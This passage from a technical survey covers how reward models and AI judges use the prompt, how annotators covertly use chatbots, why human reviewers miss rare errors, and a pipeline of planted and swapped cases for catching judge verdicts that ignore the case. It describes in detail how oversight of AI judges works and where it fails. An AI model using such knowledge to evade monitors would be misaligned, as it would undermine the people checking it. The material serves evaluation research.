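Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent and make little use of the question. The strong solver's results seem to support this, but selection gained only 2.1 points there even with the question, so there was little gain to lose. For the weak solver, selection gained 10.4 points, and removing the question reduced that gain by 3.0 points. A worked solution also tends to repeat the numbers in the question, so deleting the question may remove less information than it appears to.

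Replacing the question with a different one is more revealing than removing it. If every candidate solves the wrong problem, a reward model that checks solutions against the question has no good basis for choosing, and accuracy should fall to about the level of a single attempt. This happened with the weak solver, which suggests that its reward model used the question when given one, even though it could choose fairly well without it.

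### Separating what the prompt contributes

Mao and colleagues tried a similar swap on a reward model for general chat, QRM-Llama3-8B. They took pairs of responses from its training data, replaced each prompt with random others, and recomputed the gap between the two responses' scores. The gaps still centred on their original values.

To measure this for any pair, they split the score into a *prompt-free reward*, which depends only on the response, and a *prompt-related reward*, which needs both. The gap splits in the same way:

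$$\Delta r = \Delta r_{\text{related}} + \Delta r_{\text{free}}$$

There are endless ways to divide a number in two, so Mao and colleagues add a condition. After subtracting the prompt-free gap, the model should have no preference between the responses on average over the prompts that could have produced them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x, y_1, y_2) - \Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1, y_2)\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

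The average gives more weight to prompts that make the two responses more probable. It falls steadily as the prompt-free gap rises, so a computer can find the right gap by repeatedly halving the search range, without training another model.

We can add a plain request, "explain photosynthesis", to the two earlier prompts and weight all three equally. If the long response leads by 3 points when the user wants detail, by 2 for the plain request and by 1 when the user wants one sentence, the prompt-free gap is the average, 2. The prompt contributes +1, 0 and −1, which is never enough to change the winner. If the leads are 3, 0 and −3, the prompt-free gap is 0 and the leads come entirely from the prompt.

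Mao and colleagues use the split during training. At each step they update the model on pairs with small prompt-free gaps and put the rest back for later, and they report that this improves generalisation to new prompts. But a large prompt-free gap can be justified, since a response that contradicts itself in every paragraph is worse than a clear one under almost any prompt. The experiment with random prompts has a similar weakness, because both responses are then usually off topic and a careful reader might still prefer the better-written one.

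In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask how well one can guess the prompt from the response. They assume that a response has two causes: what the prompt asked for, and habits unrelated to it, such as wordiness or flattery. If several models answer the same prompt, their habits should differ while the influence of the prompt stays the same.

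The researchers collected four responses to each of about 20,000 prompts and trained a small decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from each response. The decoder's squared error, $s$, is low when the response reflects the prompt well. The error was lower for a response people had preferred than for a longer or more flattering rewrite of it 87.7% of the time. The decoder was no better than chance (48.7%) at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, so it measures relevance and can't replace human preferences.

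Lu and colleagues then put the error into the Bradley–Terry loss, with a weight $k$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) + k(s_c - s_r)\big)$$

If the chosen response reflects the prompt better than the rejected one, $s_c - s_r$ is negative and the model needs a larger gap between their rewards to reach the same loss, whereas a smaller gap is enough if the chosen response reflects the prompt worse. After training, the reward model doesn't need the decoder.

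| Test of the 9-billion-parameter model | Ordinary training | With the decoder's error |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, all pairs | 83.2% | 86.8% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 63.4% | 68.9% |
| RewardBench, safety | 89.7% | 88.2% |
| On-topic response scored above an off-topic rewrite | 50.0% | 64.2% |

The last row is the most relevant. Both versions in that test were long and polite, but one drifted slightly from the question. The ordinary model did no better than chance. The new training helped, but the model still got more than a third of these pairs wrong.

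Safety got worse because it is hard to infer much about a request from a good refusal. Lu and colleagues turned off the extra term for the roughly 7% of training pairs where the chosen response had a much larger error, but this only partly solved the problem. They also warn that the method may reward a response that is on topic but false.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal representation in a related way. The model computes the score from one part. The other part holds features like length and flattery, and training discourages it from carrying information about the reward.

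### What attention weights can show

In a standard reward model, the score comes from the last token of the sequence:

$$r(x, y) = W h_{\text{last}}$$

where $h_{\text{last}}$ is the model's internal representation of that token and $W$ is a list of learned weights. The prompt can affect the score only through what earlier tokens pass along by attention, so it is tempting to read the attention weights as a record of what the model used.

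In *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, Zang (2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses. Zang divided each sequence of prompt and response into ten equal parts and measured how attention accumulated across them. Attention grew fairly steadily when the model ranked a pair correctly, but jumped in the late parts when the model ranked a pair wrongly. Zang concludes that the errors came from too much attention to the end of the response.

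The weights alone don't establish that. Whatever makes some pairs hard may cause both the late jump and the error. As with prompted judges, heavy attention to a word doesn't show that changing the word would change the score.

Attention in these models runs in one direction, so each token can attend to everything before it but nothing after it. The last token therefore has access to the whole prompt, but the model can't use the response when it processes the prompt. Zang's explanation of the cause also overstates this limit. He argues that one-directional attention prevents the models from relating a token to the ones before it.

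Zang's masking experiment is better evidence because it changes the input. He hid more and more of each sequence, starting from the front, and the model's accuracy on pairs stayed stable until about 80% was hidden. Masking that much must have removed the whole prompt in many cases. The model could therefore rank these pairs mostly from the end of the response. Perhaps a person could too, if one response ended with an apology and the other with an insult.

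His remedy trains the reward model to imitate the attention of a smaller model that reads both responses together. When GPT-4o judged helpfulness, a chatbot trained on the new scores won 37% of comparisons against one trained on ordinary scores and lost 24%. The extra training could have produced this gain in some way other than by correcting misplaced attention.

### Replacing the prompt in several ways

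Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a much broader set of substitutions. For the main ones, they used HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings of two responses to each prompt. They kept each response and replaced its prompt. The *wrong-prompt margin* is how far the score fell, measured in standard deviations of the original scores. The table shows three of their six main reward models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters.

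| Replacement prompt | Skywork-V2 | ArmoRM | Tulu-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.16 | 3.65 | 1.09 |
| Random, about the same length | 3.14 | 3.65 | 1.06 |
| Nearest in wording | 3.09 | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| Nearest in meaning | 3.04 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| A related task | 2.16 | 1.90 | 1.08 |
| A paraphrase (average change in either direction) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The paraphrases serve as a baseline, since rewording a question shouldn't change the score much. All three models' scores change far more with a wrong prompt than with a reworded one, so they clearly depend on the prompt. Matching the prompts' length makes almost no difference, which rules out length as the only cause. The nearest prompts came from the same dataset of about 500, so most were probably still quite different requests. When the replacement was a narrower sub-question of the original, the margins for the six models fell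 to between 0.70 and 1.29.

These results are compatible with those of Mao and colleagues, although the two groups tested different models. A random prompt could lower both responses' scores by three standard deviations and leave the gap between them unchanged. The scores would then reflect that neither response fits the prompt, but the ranking would still depend on features unrelated to it. Prompt offsets make the margin for any single response harder to interpret, because moving the response to a new prompt also changes the offset. Averaging over many random prompts should largely cancel this effect.

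Reward models usually compute the score at the position of a special marker at the end of the response, so leaving the marker out can invalidate the test. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski omitted it, the margin fell from 3.16 to 0.51 for Skywork-V2 and from 3.64 to 0.68 for ArmoRM. A developer who forgot the marker would wrongly conclude that the prompt hardly affects these models' scores, because the scores were read from the wrong position.

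### Scores that cluster by prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts:

$$\text{between-prompt share} = \frac{\text{variance between prompts}}{\text{variance between prompts} + \text{variance within prompts}}$$

If two responses to one prompt score 8 and 9 and two responses to another score 1 and 2, nearly all the variation in scores is between prompts. On HelpSteer2, the share of variation between prompts was 0.34 to 0.64 for the six reward models and −0.01 for the human ratings (the estimate can fall below zero by chance). So the models consistently scored the responses to some prompts higher than those to others, while people did not.

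Offsets that the Bradley–Terry loss does not penalize can't be the whole explanation. Three of the six models were trained on ratings of single responses, where an offset does increase the loss. Two prompted judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also had shares of 0.46 and 0.50.

The clustering also doesn't prove that the models use the prompt. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the six shares were still 0.44 to 0.59. Two answers about tax law resemble each other in topic and style, so a model can score them alike without seeing the question. On the older HelpSteer dataset, though, the clusters had little to do with quality once the prompts were replaced. Each prompt's average score had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 with its average human rating when the models had the real prompts, and −0.03 to 0.15 when they had the generic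 one. An odd, uninformative instruction may also have disrupted the scoring in other ways.

The human share isn't near zero on every dataset. On HelpSteer, where one annotator rated each response independently, it was 0.26, against 0.45 to 0.65 for the models. The two datasets differ in their responses, annotators and rating procedure, so it is unclear which of these accounts for the difference in the human share.

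### Why these tests don't pick the best reward model

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski warn that neither the between-prompt share nor the wrong-prompt margin shows which reward model selects better responses. Suppose a developer keeps the highest-scoring 30% of responses in a dataset. Stretching the high scores and squeezing the low ones, without changing their order, changes the between-prompt share, but the developer still keeps the same responses. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt preserves the ranking within every prompt but can greatly change which responses the developer keeps.

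Their comparison of nine models supports the warning. On the 0-to-4 helpfulness scale, the model with the largest wrong-prompt margin and the one with the lowest between-prompt share each selected responses 0.04 to 0.09 points below those the best model selected.

Adjusting the scores to look more like the human ratings on HelpSteer2 did more harm. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated extra responses to each HelpSteer prompt and subtracted the average score of those responses from the score of every response to that prompt. This keeps the ranking within each prompt but removes much of the difference between prompts. It lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Some prompts had better responses than others, and the original scores partly reflected that.

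## Human annotators, including those who use chatbots

The studies of reward models took human annotators' ratings as the standard. The survey methods ought to suit these annotators better than they suit AI judges. But annotators can now paste their work into a chatbot, and some now check verdicts an AI has already given instead of judging cases from scratch.

### Chatbot use in an online survey

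Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 people in July and August 2025 to answer questions about drones and privacy. They recruited 150 on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, and 100 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The survey page recorded typing, copying, pasting and switches between browser tabs.

The researchers suspected chatbot use when a participant copied a passage from the survey and pasted one from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted to using a chatbot. They had no way to confirm these suspicions. Their criteria would flag someone who drafts answers in a word processor but miss someone who retypes a chatbot's answer.

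| Version of the survey | Platform | People | Suspected of using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Ten minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Five minutes, pasting disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 | at least 27.5% |

Asking annotators not to use AI is easy, but the drop from four suspects to none could easily be chance. Disabling paste seems to have reduced chatbot use, though Xu and Malkin estimated that figure by reading the answers, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. In that group, 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to leave pasting enabled and record it.

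The 83.7% figure probably reflects Mechanical Turk more than annotators in general. About 41% of the people in that group had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

Xu and Malkin also looked for other signs of chatbot use, leaving out the group that couldn't paste:

| Sign | Suspected chatbot users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Failed a multiple-choice comprehension question | 33% | 9% |
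| Median time on the survey | 607 seconds | 372 seconds |
| Used more than one word for the shape of a red ball | 41% | 6% |
| Chose a scientist as an ideal dinner guest | 35% | under 1% |

The first row is odd because every chatbot that Xu and Malkin tried got the comprehension question right. They suggest that some people used a chatbot for the open questions and clicked through the rest without reading. Excluding everyone who failed the question would have removed 15 of the 46 suspects and 14 other people.

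The rates in the first table imply that 41 of the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 other people came from Prolific. All four comparisons in the second table may therefore mainly show how the two platforms differ.

The difference in time wasn't statistically reliable, but it gives no reason to think that a minimum time would catch chatbot users. Asking people directly whether they had used AI worked only on Mechanical Turk, where 19 of 49 people admitted it. Nobody on Prolific did, including the five people suspected because of their pasting. Frequent switching between tabs identified suspects with 79.9% accuracy, only slightly better than the 77% from assuming that nobody used a chatbot.

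Browser agents, which can fill in a whole survey unaided, were not yet widely available that summer. When Xu and Malkin tested three of them in February 2026, Gemini's agent refused every time. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Claude's agent refused all 30 times and Perplexity's completed the survey 7 times out of 30. The agents that finished a survey nearly always identified themselves as AI, though a user could presumably tell them to lie.

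### Why a chatbot user can pass a reading check

An annotator who uses a chatbot can submit a verdict that depends on the case but involves none of her own judgment. Suppose she has to choose the better of two answers about a tax rule, and she pastes the instructions and both answers into a chatbot and picks the one it recommends. If the instructions contain an attention check, the chatbot will find it, as Westwood's automatic respondent did. The verdict may also pass a swap test, because the chatbot read both answers and would have chosen differently if someone had reversed the facts.

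That matters when a developer wants to know what people think, or wants an independent check on an AI judge. Say that a judge agrees with people's own verdicts 70% of the time, and that 30% of the "human" labels actually come from the same model as the judge, which agrees with itself 95% of the time. The measured agreement will be

$$0.7 \times 70\% + 0.3 \times 95\% = 77.5\%$$

The judge looks better than it is, and screening out careless annotators won't help, because the copied labels look careful.

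Pasting is also a weaker clue in annotation than in surveys. An annotator who only has to click on an answer pastes nothing back, and can send the case to a chatbot as a screenshot. Requiring a short written reason would restore some of the evidence, but writing one takes time, and an honest annotator may want a chatbot's help with the English. Xu and Malkin couldn't distinguish people who had a chatbot polish their own ideas from people who had no ideas of their own.

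### How annotation studies screen people

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used stricter screening than most studies. It tested whether a language model's explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each of 19 students judged 16 answers to competition maths problems, half with an explanation and half without.

To take part, the students had to pass a test of the same kind of work. The main task then included one planted item, an easy problem whose worked solution contained an obvious error. Pay ranged from 60 to 100 yuan, depending mostly on accuracy. Very short response times and ratings that hardly varied could lower the pay. The students knew they might not be paid at all if they failed the planted item. The software logged copying, screenshots and tab changes, and ended a session after three serious violations.

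All 19 students passed the planted item. Perhaps they were all attentive, which would be unsurprising after that entry test, but the item could easily have missed an inattentive student, since anyone guessing between "correct" and "incorrect" would have passed half the time. Seven of the 19 also triggered at least one violation, but violations included innocent actions such as clicking on another window.

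Other studies do less to check attention. *I understand your perspective* (2026) asked people which of two messages was more likely to change someone's mind. It used two simple attention checks because the platform required them, and excluded everyone who failed. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) reviewed 2,669 annotation tasks in language research and found that the share with reported screening of crowdworkers fell from 24.3% in 2018–2021 to 17.9% in 2022–2025. The share that relied on crowdsourcing fell faster, from 46.7% to 25.0%, so screening may not have become rarer among crowdsourced tasks.

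Paying annotators for accuracy requires knowing the right answers, and it may not help much. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent effect of a performance bonus on people checking AI suggestions.

### Errors that reviewers seldom see

Zhu and colleagues point out that a reviewer who approves everything will be right as often as the AI is. Such a reviewer is in effect a human Judge A. Even a reviewer who is trying may drift towards approving everything, because people are bad at spotting things that rarely appear.

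Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with artificial X-rays of baggage. Later studies found the same with road hazards, medical images and other material. The table gives the share of targets that people missed. The figures for the 2005 experiment come from *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, those for a later experiment from WBUR (2011), and those for an airport-screening game from the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

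| Task | How common the target was | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial baggage (2005) | 50% of images | 7% |
| | 1% of images | 30% |
| Baggage X-rays with guns and knives | 50% of images | about 20% |
| | 2% of images | 40% to 45% |
| Airport-screening game | Each item in more than 1% of bags | 8% |
| | Each item in under 0.15% of bags | 73% |

The game's figures come from *The ultra-rare-item effect*, in which Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches. The game's rare and common items were different objects, so some of that gap may come from how hard each object was to recognise.

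A reviewer could miss rare errors by giving up sooner, which is a failure to read the case, or by reading everything but demanding stronger evidence before objecting. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes evidence of early stopping. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and say "nothing there" faster. But Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the main change was a higher threshold for reporting a target. The threshold rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, with no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other things. Small studies tended to find the largest shifts, so the true average is probably lower.

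A higher threshold for objecting can by itself make a reviewer miss many more errors. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 checks 1,000 AI verdicts, of which 10 are wrong. With a neutral threshold, she catches about 8 of the errors but also objects to about 157 correct verdicts. If she raises her threshold until she objects to only 1% of the correct verdicts, she raises about 10 false alarms and catches about 4 errors. This can be reasonable, since it spares her colleagues nearly 150 pointless disputes, but anyone relying on her to catch errors should know that she now misses most of them.

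Caruso and colleagues also found that the threshold rose more when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. People who are repeatedly told that there was nothing to find presumably come to expect nothing. Reviewers of AI verdicts rarely get feedback so promptly, so the laboratory figures may overstate how much their threshold rises.

Some misses are just slips. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people respond hastily when targets are rare, and that they miss far fewer if they can correct their last response. An "undo" button is easy to add and worth trying before anything more elaborate.

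### Planted threats in baggage X-rays

Airports deal with the problem by making threats appear more often. A *threat image projection* system adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and tells the screener afterwards that the threat was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries require such systems. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain if they detect too few of the planted threats, and can't return to work until they pass a test.

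At the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners detected 88% of the planted threats, but they may do worse on real ones. When 51 professional screeners examined a sample of the planted images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic, for example because a gun overlapped a shoe in an impossible way or lay on top of a small purse where no terrorist would put it. They judged 65% of the images of loose items in a tray to be unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags. A screener can detect a badly placed gun by noticing that the picture looks wrong, much as an AI judge might detect a doctored coding session by noticing the editing.

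Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained one. For about half of the students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, which raised the share of displays with a target to 25%. After each response to an extra display, they showed the student where the T was. These students found more of the real Ts than the others did, and their false alarms stayed rare.

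When students had to look for both T and O but the planted displays contained only one of them, they got better at finding only that one. A reviewer who sees planted arithmetic errors may therefore get better at noticing arithmetic errors but not invented citations. The improvement seemed to come from making targets appear more common, not from the feedback.

Planting cases isn't always the best use of a reviewer's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases to breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and those also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, but they used letters, which were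 easier to tell apart than a cyst and a tumour.

### Experiments on people who check AI verdicts

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) secretly changed some of an AI judge's scores by at least two points. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities. They then saw the judge's score and reasons for each quality and rated how much they agreed. The researchers told them only that the judge could be wrong and that they should check it.

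The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the judge's sound scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. This was probably easier than ordinary review, since the experts had already scored every video themselves and 34 of the 120 scores they saw were false. A reviewer who has not formed an opinion beforehand and sees only one false score in a hundred could well do worse.

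Some misses came from a lack of knowledge rather than inattention. One video put DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI judge spotted the mistake, but in the first round all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge.

Beck and colleagues tested whether reviewers save themselves work by approving suggestions, in a much larger experiment with 2,784 people. Participants checked carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. Those who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. This closely fits the textbook description of satisficing, because approving a suggestion let them move on without having to correct it.

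People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic characteristic did. Sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts, who accepted too much of the AI's output. A company that rates reviewers by how often they agree with the AI would therefore tend to lose its best reviewers.

People don't always overtrust AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Only 9.0% of one sample and 3.9% of the other followed wrong advice from an AI, and both samples rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that overreliance seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Reviewing a long queue of verdicts seems likely to encourage overreliance when approving takes one click and objecting takes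 extra work.

### The cost of excluding people

The argument for strict exclusion is that a few careless people can ruin an estimate, especially of something rare. If 2% of chatbot answers are dangerous and 5% of annotators click "safe" or "dangerous" at random, about 4.4% of all labels will be "dangerous", more than double the true rate. Careless answers can also hide part of a real effect, as they seem to have done in Brühlmann and colleagues' website experiment.

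When most annotators are attentive, someone who fails an attention check may still be more likely to be attentive than careless. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 annotators are attentive, and that attentive people fail a check 10% of the time and careless people 70%. Then 90 attentive people and 70 careless ones fail, so most of the people excluded were paying attention. Excluding only people who fail two such checks would remove 9 attentive people and 49 careless ones, if the failures are independent. That is a much better result, although 21 more careless people stay in.

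Excluding annotators can also change whose views count. Suppose 100 annotators judge whether a joke is offensive, and 80 of them are native English speakers. If 20% of the native speakers and 60% of the others find it offensive, the overall figure is 28%. If a wordy attention check then excludes 10% of the native speakers and 30% of the others, the non-native share of the panel falls from 20% to 16%, and the overall figure falls to 26.5%. The speed screens in the Finnish vocabulary test had a similar flaw.

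Checks based on agreement with earlier raters are riskier still. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested annotators with four questions on which earlier raters had agreed strongly. Such a check is reasonable if the questions are so clear that only someone who hadn't read them could disagree. On a contested question, though, it selects for people who think like the earlier raters, and it can't distinguish someone with an unusual but considered view from someone clicking at random.

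Planted items for annotators should therefore have answers that don't depend on opinion, such as the date of a battle. A developer can tell dissent from carelessness on the contested cases by applying the idea behind the swap test to the annotator's other verdicts. A person who finds jokes about disability offensive will rate them differently from otherwise similar jokes about the weather, and will do so again next week with new jokes, while someone clicking at random will show no such consistent difference.

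Developers can also give people who fail a second chance, which worked well for Oppenheimer and colleagues. Another option is to give less weight to annotators whose attention is in doubt instead of dropping them. In the example with 1,000 annotators, someone who fails one check still has a 56% chance of having been attentive, so their labels could get a weight of 0.56, compared with 0.96 for someone who passes. These weights don't fix the problem with the joke, because attentive people who weren't native speakers would still lose influence. Scaling each group back to its original share would restore the 28%, if the people who failed think like the members of their group who passed.

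The evidence is too thin to recommend one exclusion rule for every task, and Ward and Meade offer recommendations for several levels of screening. A study can still set its rule in advance and report results both with and without the people it excludes, as Nghiem and colleagues did for their interview questions. If the two sets of results differ, readers need to know how many people failed the screening and who they were.

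## Combining the tests in an oversight pipeline

Planted items and swaps might show that a judge misses a quarter of the errors in long answers, but they do not identify which of last month's verdicts to distrust. Other tests can check a single live verdict, though they produce more false alarms. A developer who relies on a judge therefore needs different tests at different stages.

Suppose a company uses a judge to mark 10,000 chatbot answers a month as right or wrong. The table lists five steps, with rough costs for a small set of tests.

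| Step | Tests or actions that fit | Extra cost | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualify the judge | Swaps, planted items, blank inputs, order swaps, repeated requests | About 800 calls and 200 hand-edited cases | The judge on average |
| Test it during live work | Planted and swapped cases | About 100 calls a month, plus checking the cases | The judge on average, over time |
| Flag verdicts | An error added to the live case, a changed order or rubric | At least one call per verdict | One verdict, with many false alarms |
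| Deal with the flags | Rerun, second judge, abstention, human review | One or more calls, or several minutes of a person's time, per flag | One verdict |
| Repeat after a change | The qualification tests | About 800 calls, and new edits if the cases have changed | The judge on average |

### Qualifying the judge

The company could take 200 past cases, prepare a right and a wrong version of each, and have the judge grade every version twice. This provides both a swap test and its baseline. Judges that compare two answers also need an order swap, judges that grade images or recordings need a blank-input test, and a reward model needs the test with two prompts and two responses. The Judge Datasheet is a convenient format for publishing some of these results.

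*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) estimates that GPT-6 Astra costs about $12 per 1,000 judgments at low reasoning effort, so 800 calls would cost less than $10. At ten minutes each, the edits would take a person 33 hours.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compares judges with people on code summaries and descriptions of code changes, and warns that pooling the labels of people who disagree often makes judges appear to match or surpass humans. For example, if three annotators split two to one, a judge that sides with the majority matches the pooled label, but one annotator doesn't. The company should use cases with clear answers, or compare judges and people separately on cases where annotators agreed and cases where they didn't.

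### Testing during live work

Live cases may be longer or harder than the qualification set, so the company should keep testing. Testing fifty defective and fifty sound cases a month adds 1% to the number of calls. Fifty varied defects are enough to expose a judge that skips a fifth of its cases, but detecting smaller lapses will take several months of results.

Live answers are the best source of test cases. A language model can add an error to a live answer, much as Apollo Research did with coding sessions, and the result is defective whether or not the original was sound. Sound cases take more work because a person has to verify that nothing is wrong with them.

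The company also has to remove the verdicts on planted cases from its records. Otherwise, deliberately broken answers could count against the chatbot in a benchmark or be rewarded in training.

### How often a flag is right

A company can test a single verdict of "right" by having a language model add an error to the answer and then having the judge grade it again. If the judge still marks the answer "right", the company flags the original verdict. The flag is a false alarm if the judge read the original answer but overlooked the added error. The test can also miss a verdict that came from the judge's prior expectations rather than the answer, if the edit changes something else the judge reacts to, such as length.

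Suppose that 10% of verdicts are prior-driven, and that the test flags 80% of these and 10% of the others. Out of 10,000 verdicts, it flags 800 of the 1,000 prior-driven ones and 900 of the other 9,000. Only 800 of the 1,700 flags, or 47%, are right. In general,

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{ph}{ph + (1-p)f}$$

where $p$ is the share of verdicts that are prior-driven, $h$ is the share of those that the test flags, and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. If only 2% of verdicts were prior-driven, just 14% of the flags would be right.

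A second test can help. The table assumes that it has the same error rates as the first.

| Rule for flagging | Flags | Prior-driven verdicts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1,700 | 80% | 47% |
| Both tests, independent | 730 | 64% | 88% |
| Either test, independent | 2,670 | 96% | 36% |
| Both tests, false alarms mostly on hard cases | 960 | 64% | 67% |

If a person spends five minutes on each flagged verdict, one test creates about 142 hours of work a month. Requiring two independent tests to agree reduces that to about 61 hours. The second test only has to run on the 1,700 verdicts that the first one flagged, which would cost about $20 at GPT-6 Astra's price. But requiring agreement also misses 160 more prior-driven verdicts than using one test.

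A judge or annotator can reach the correct verdict without attending to the case, so a reviewer who agrees with a flagged verdict hasn't shown that the flag was a false alarm.

The last row of the table is more realistic than the second, because hard cases tend to set off both tests. A judge that reads a long proof closely may still overlook an added error. It may also change its verdict when someone rewords the rubric, because it was unsure to begin with. The last row assumes that a fifth of the verdicts that aren't prior-driven concern hard cases, and that each test gives a false alarm on 42% of those and 2% of the rest. Each test's overall false alarm rate is still 10%, but the number of verdicts that both tests wrongly flag rises from 90 to 320.

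Li and colleagues found this kind of overlap in JEV, a commercial judge that returns only a verdict and a probability for each option. Reversing the order of the answers changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, and 92 of those 95 were among the 30% of pairs on which its confidence was below 0.9. If these changes were unrelated to confidence, only about 29 would have been in that group. For this judge, an order swap and a confidence threshold are nearly the same test. The overlap was much weaker for some other judges. For example, 70% of Qwen3.5 27B's changed verdicts were on pairs where its confidence was 0.9 or higher. A company can measure the overlap for its own judge on the qualification cases.

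### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

The 80% and 10% in the example are generous. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tests whether a panel's wrong majority verdicts can be predicted without labels. Five open-weight judges compared pairs of answers from two benchmarks in both orders and with three rubrics: an ordinary one, one requiring the judge to reject any answer with a material error, and one requiring it to check the facts first. With six conditions and five judges, each pair received 30 judgments.

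They fitted a model that separates the influence of the pair, the judge and the condition:

$$\log\frac{p_{ijc}}{1-p_{ijc}} = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \varepsilon_{ijc}$$

Here $p_{ijc}$ is the probability that judge $j$ assigns to the first answer of pair $i$ under condition $c$, wherever that answer appears on the page. The term $q_i$ is the panel's shared preference for that answer, $a_j$ is how strongly the judge follows that preference, and $b_j$ is the judge's own leaning. The term $\delta_c$ is the condition's average effect, $\kappa_{jc}$ is its additional effect on judge $j$, and $\varepsilon_{ijc}$ is the remainder.

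From this they calculated three warning signs for each pair: how undecided the panel was, how poorly each judge's probability matched a prediction from the other judges, and how sensitive the verdict was to the conditions. They converted each to a percentile $z$ and combined them:

$$\text{risk} = 1 - \big[(1-z_1)(1-z_2)(1-z_3)\big]^{1/3}$$

| | LLMBar | LLMEval² |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdicts that were wrong | 37.1% | 21.0% |
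| Wrong verdicts in the half with the lowest risk | 23.8% | 16.0% |
| Chance that a wrong verdict gets a higher risk than a right one | 0.654 | 0.632 |

In the last row, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the risks of wrong and right verdicts follow normal curves of equal width, the test in the flag example would score about 0.93. Under the same assumption, a test that scores 0.654 would catch just under a quarter of wrong verdicts if it were set to flag 10% of right ones. If 10% of all verdicts were wrong, only about 21% of those it flagged would be wrong.

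The method did somewhat better on larger benchmarks. Across all five, it averaged 0.702, compared with 0.673 for the best simpler measure of uncertainty. It was most useful when the panel agreed. Among pairs with identical votes, it averaged 0.693, compared with 0.621 for the best alternative. In one case, all 17 judges chose the answer that people had not preferred, and the risk score was still 0.967.

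Ba and colleagues don't report how well sensitivity to the conditions works alone. They measure it by taking the average effect of each condition and calculating how far that effect would move the panel's estimated preference on a pair, not by counting how often the verdicts on that pair changed. The first and third warning signs therefore come from the same estimate, and both tend to be high when the panel is nearly undecided, so they overlap within a single score as the separate tests do.

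### What to do with a flagged verdict

Rerunning the judge is the cheapest response, and it works if the judge skips cases at random. Judge C reads only 30% of cases. If it reads a different random 30% in each run, it rejects a given wrong answer in about 28% of runs. If the company then flags any answer that C rejects at least once in five runs, it catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 11% of right ones. If C always skips the same cases, this rule catches no more than 30% of wrong answers, however many times the company runs C.

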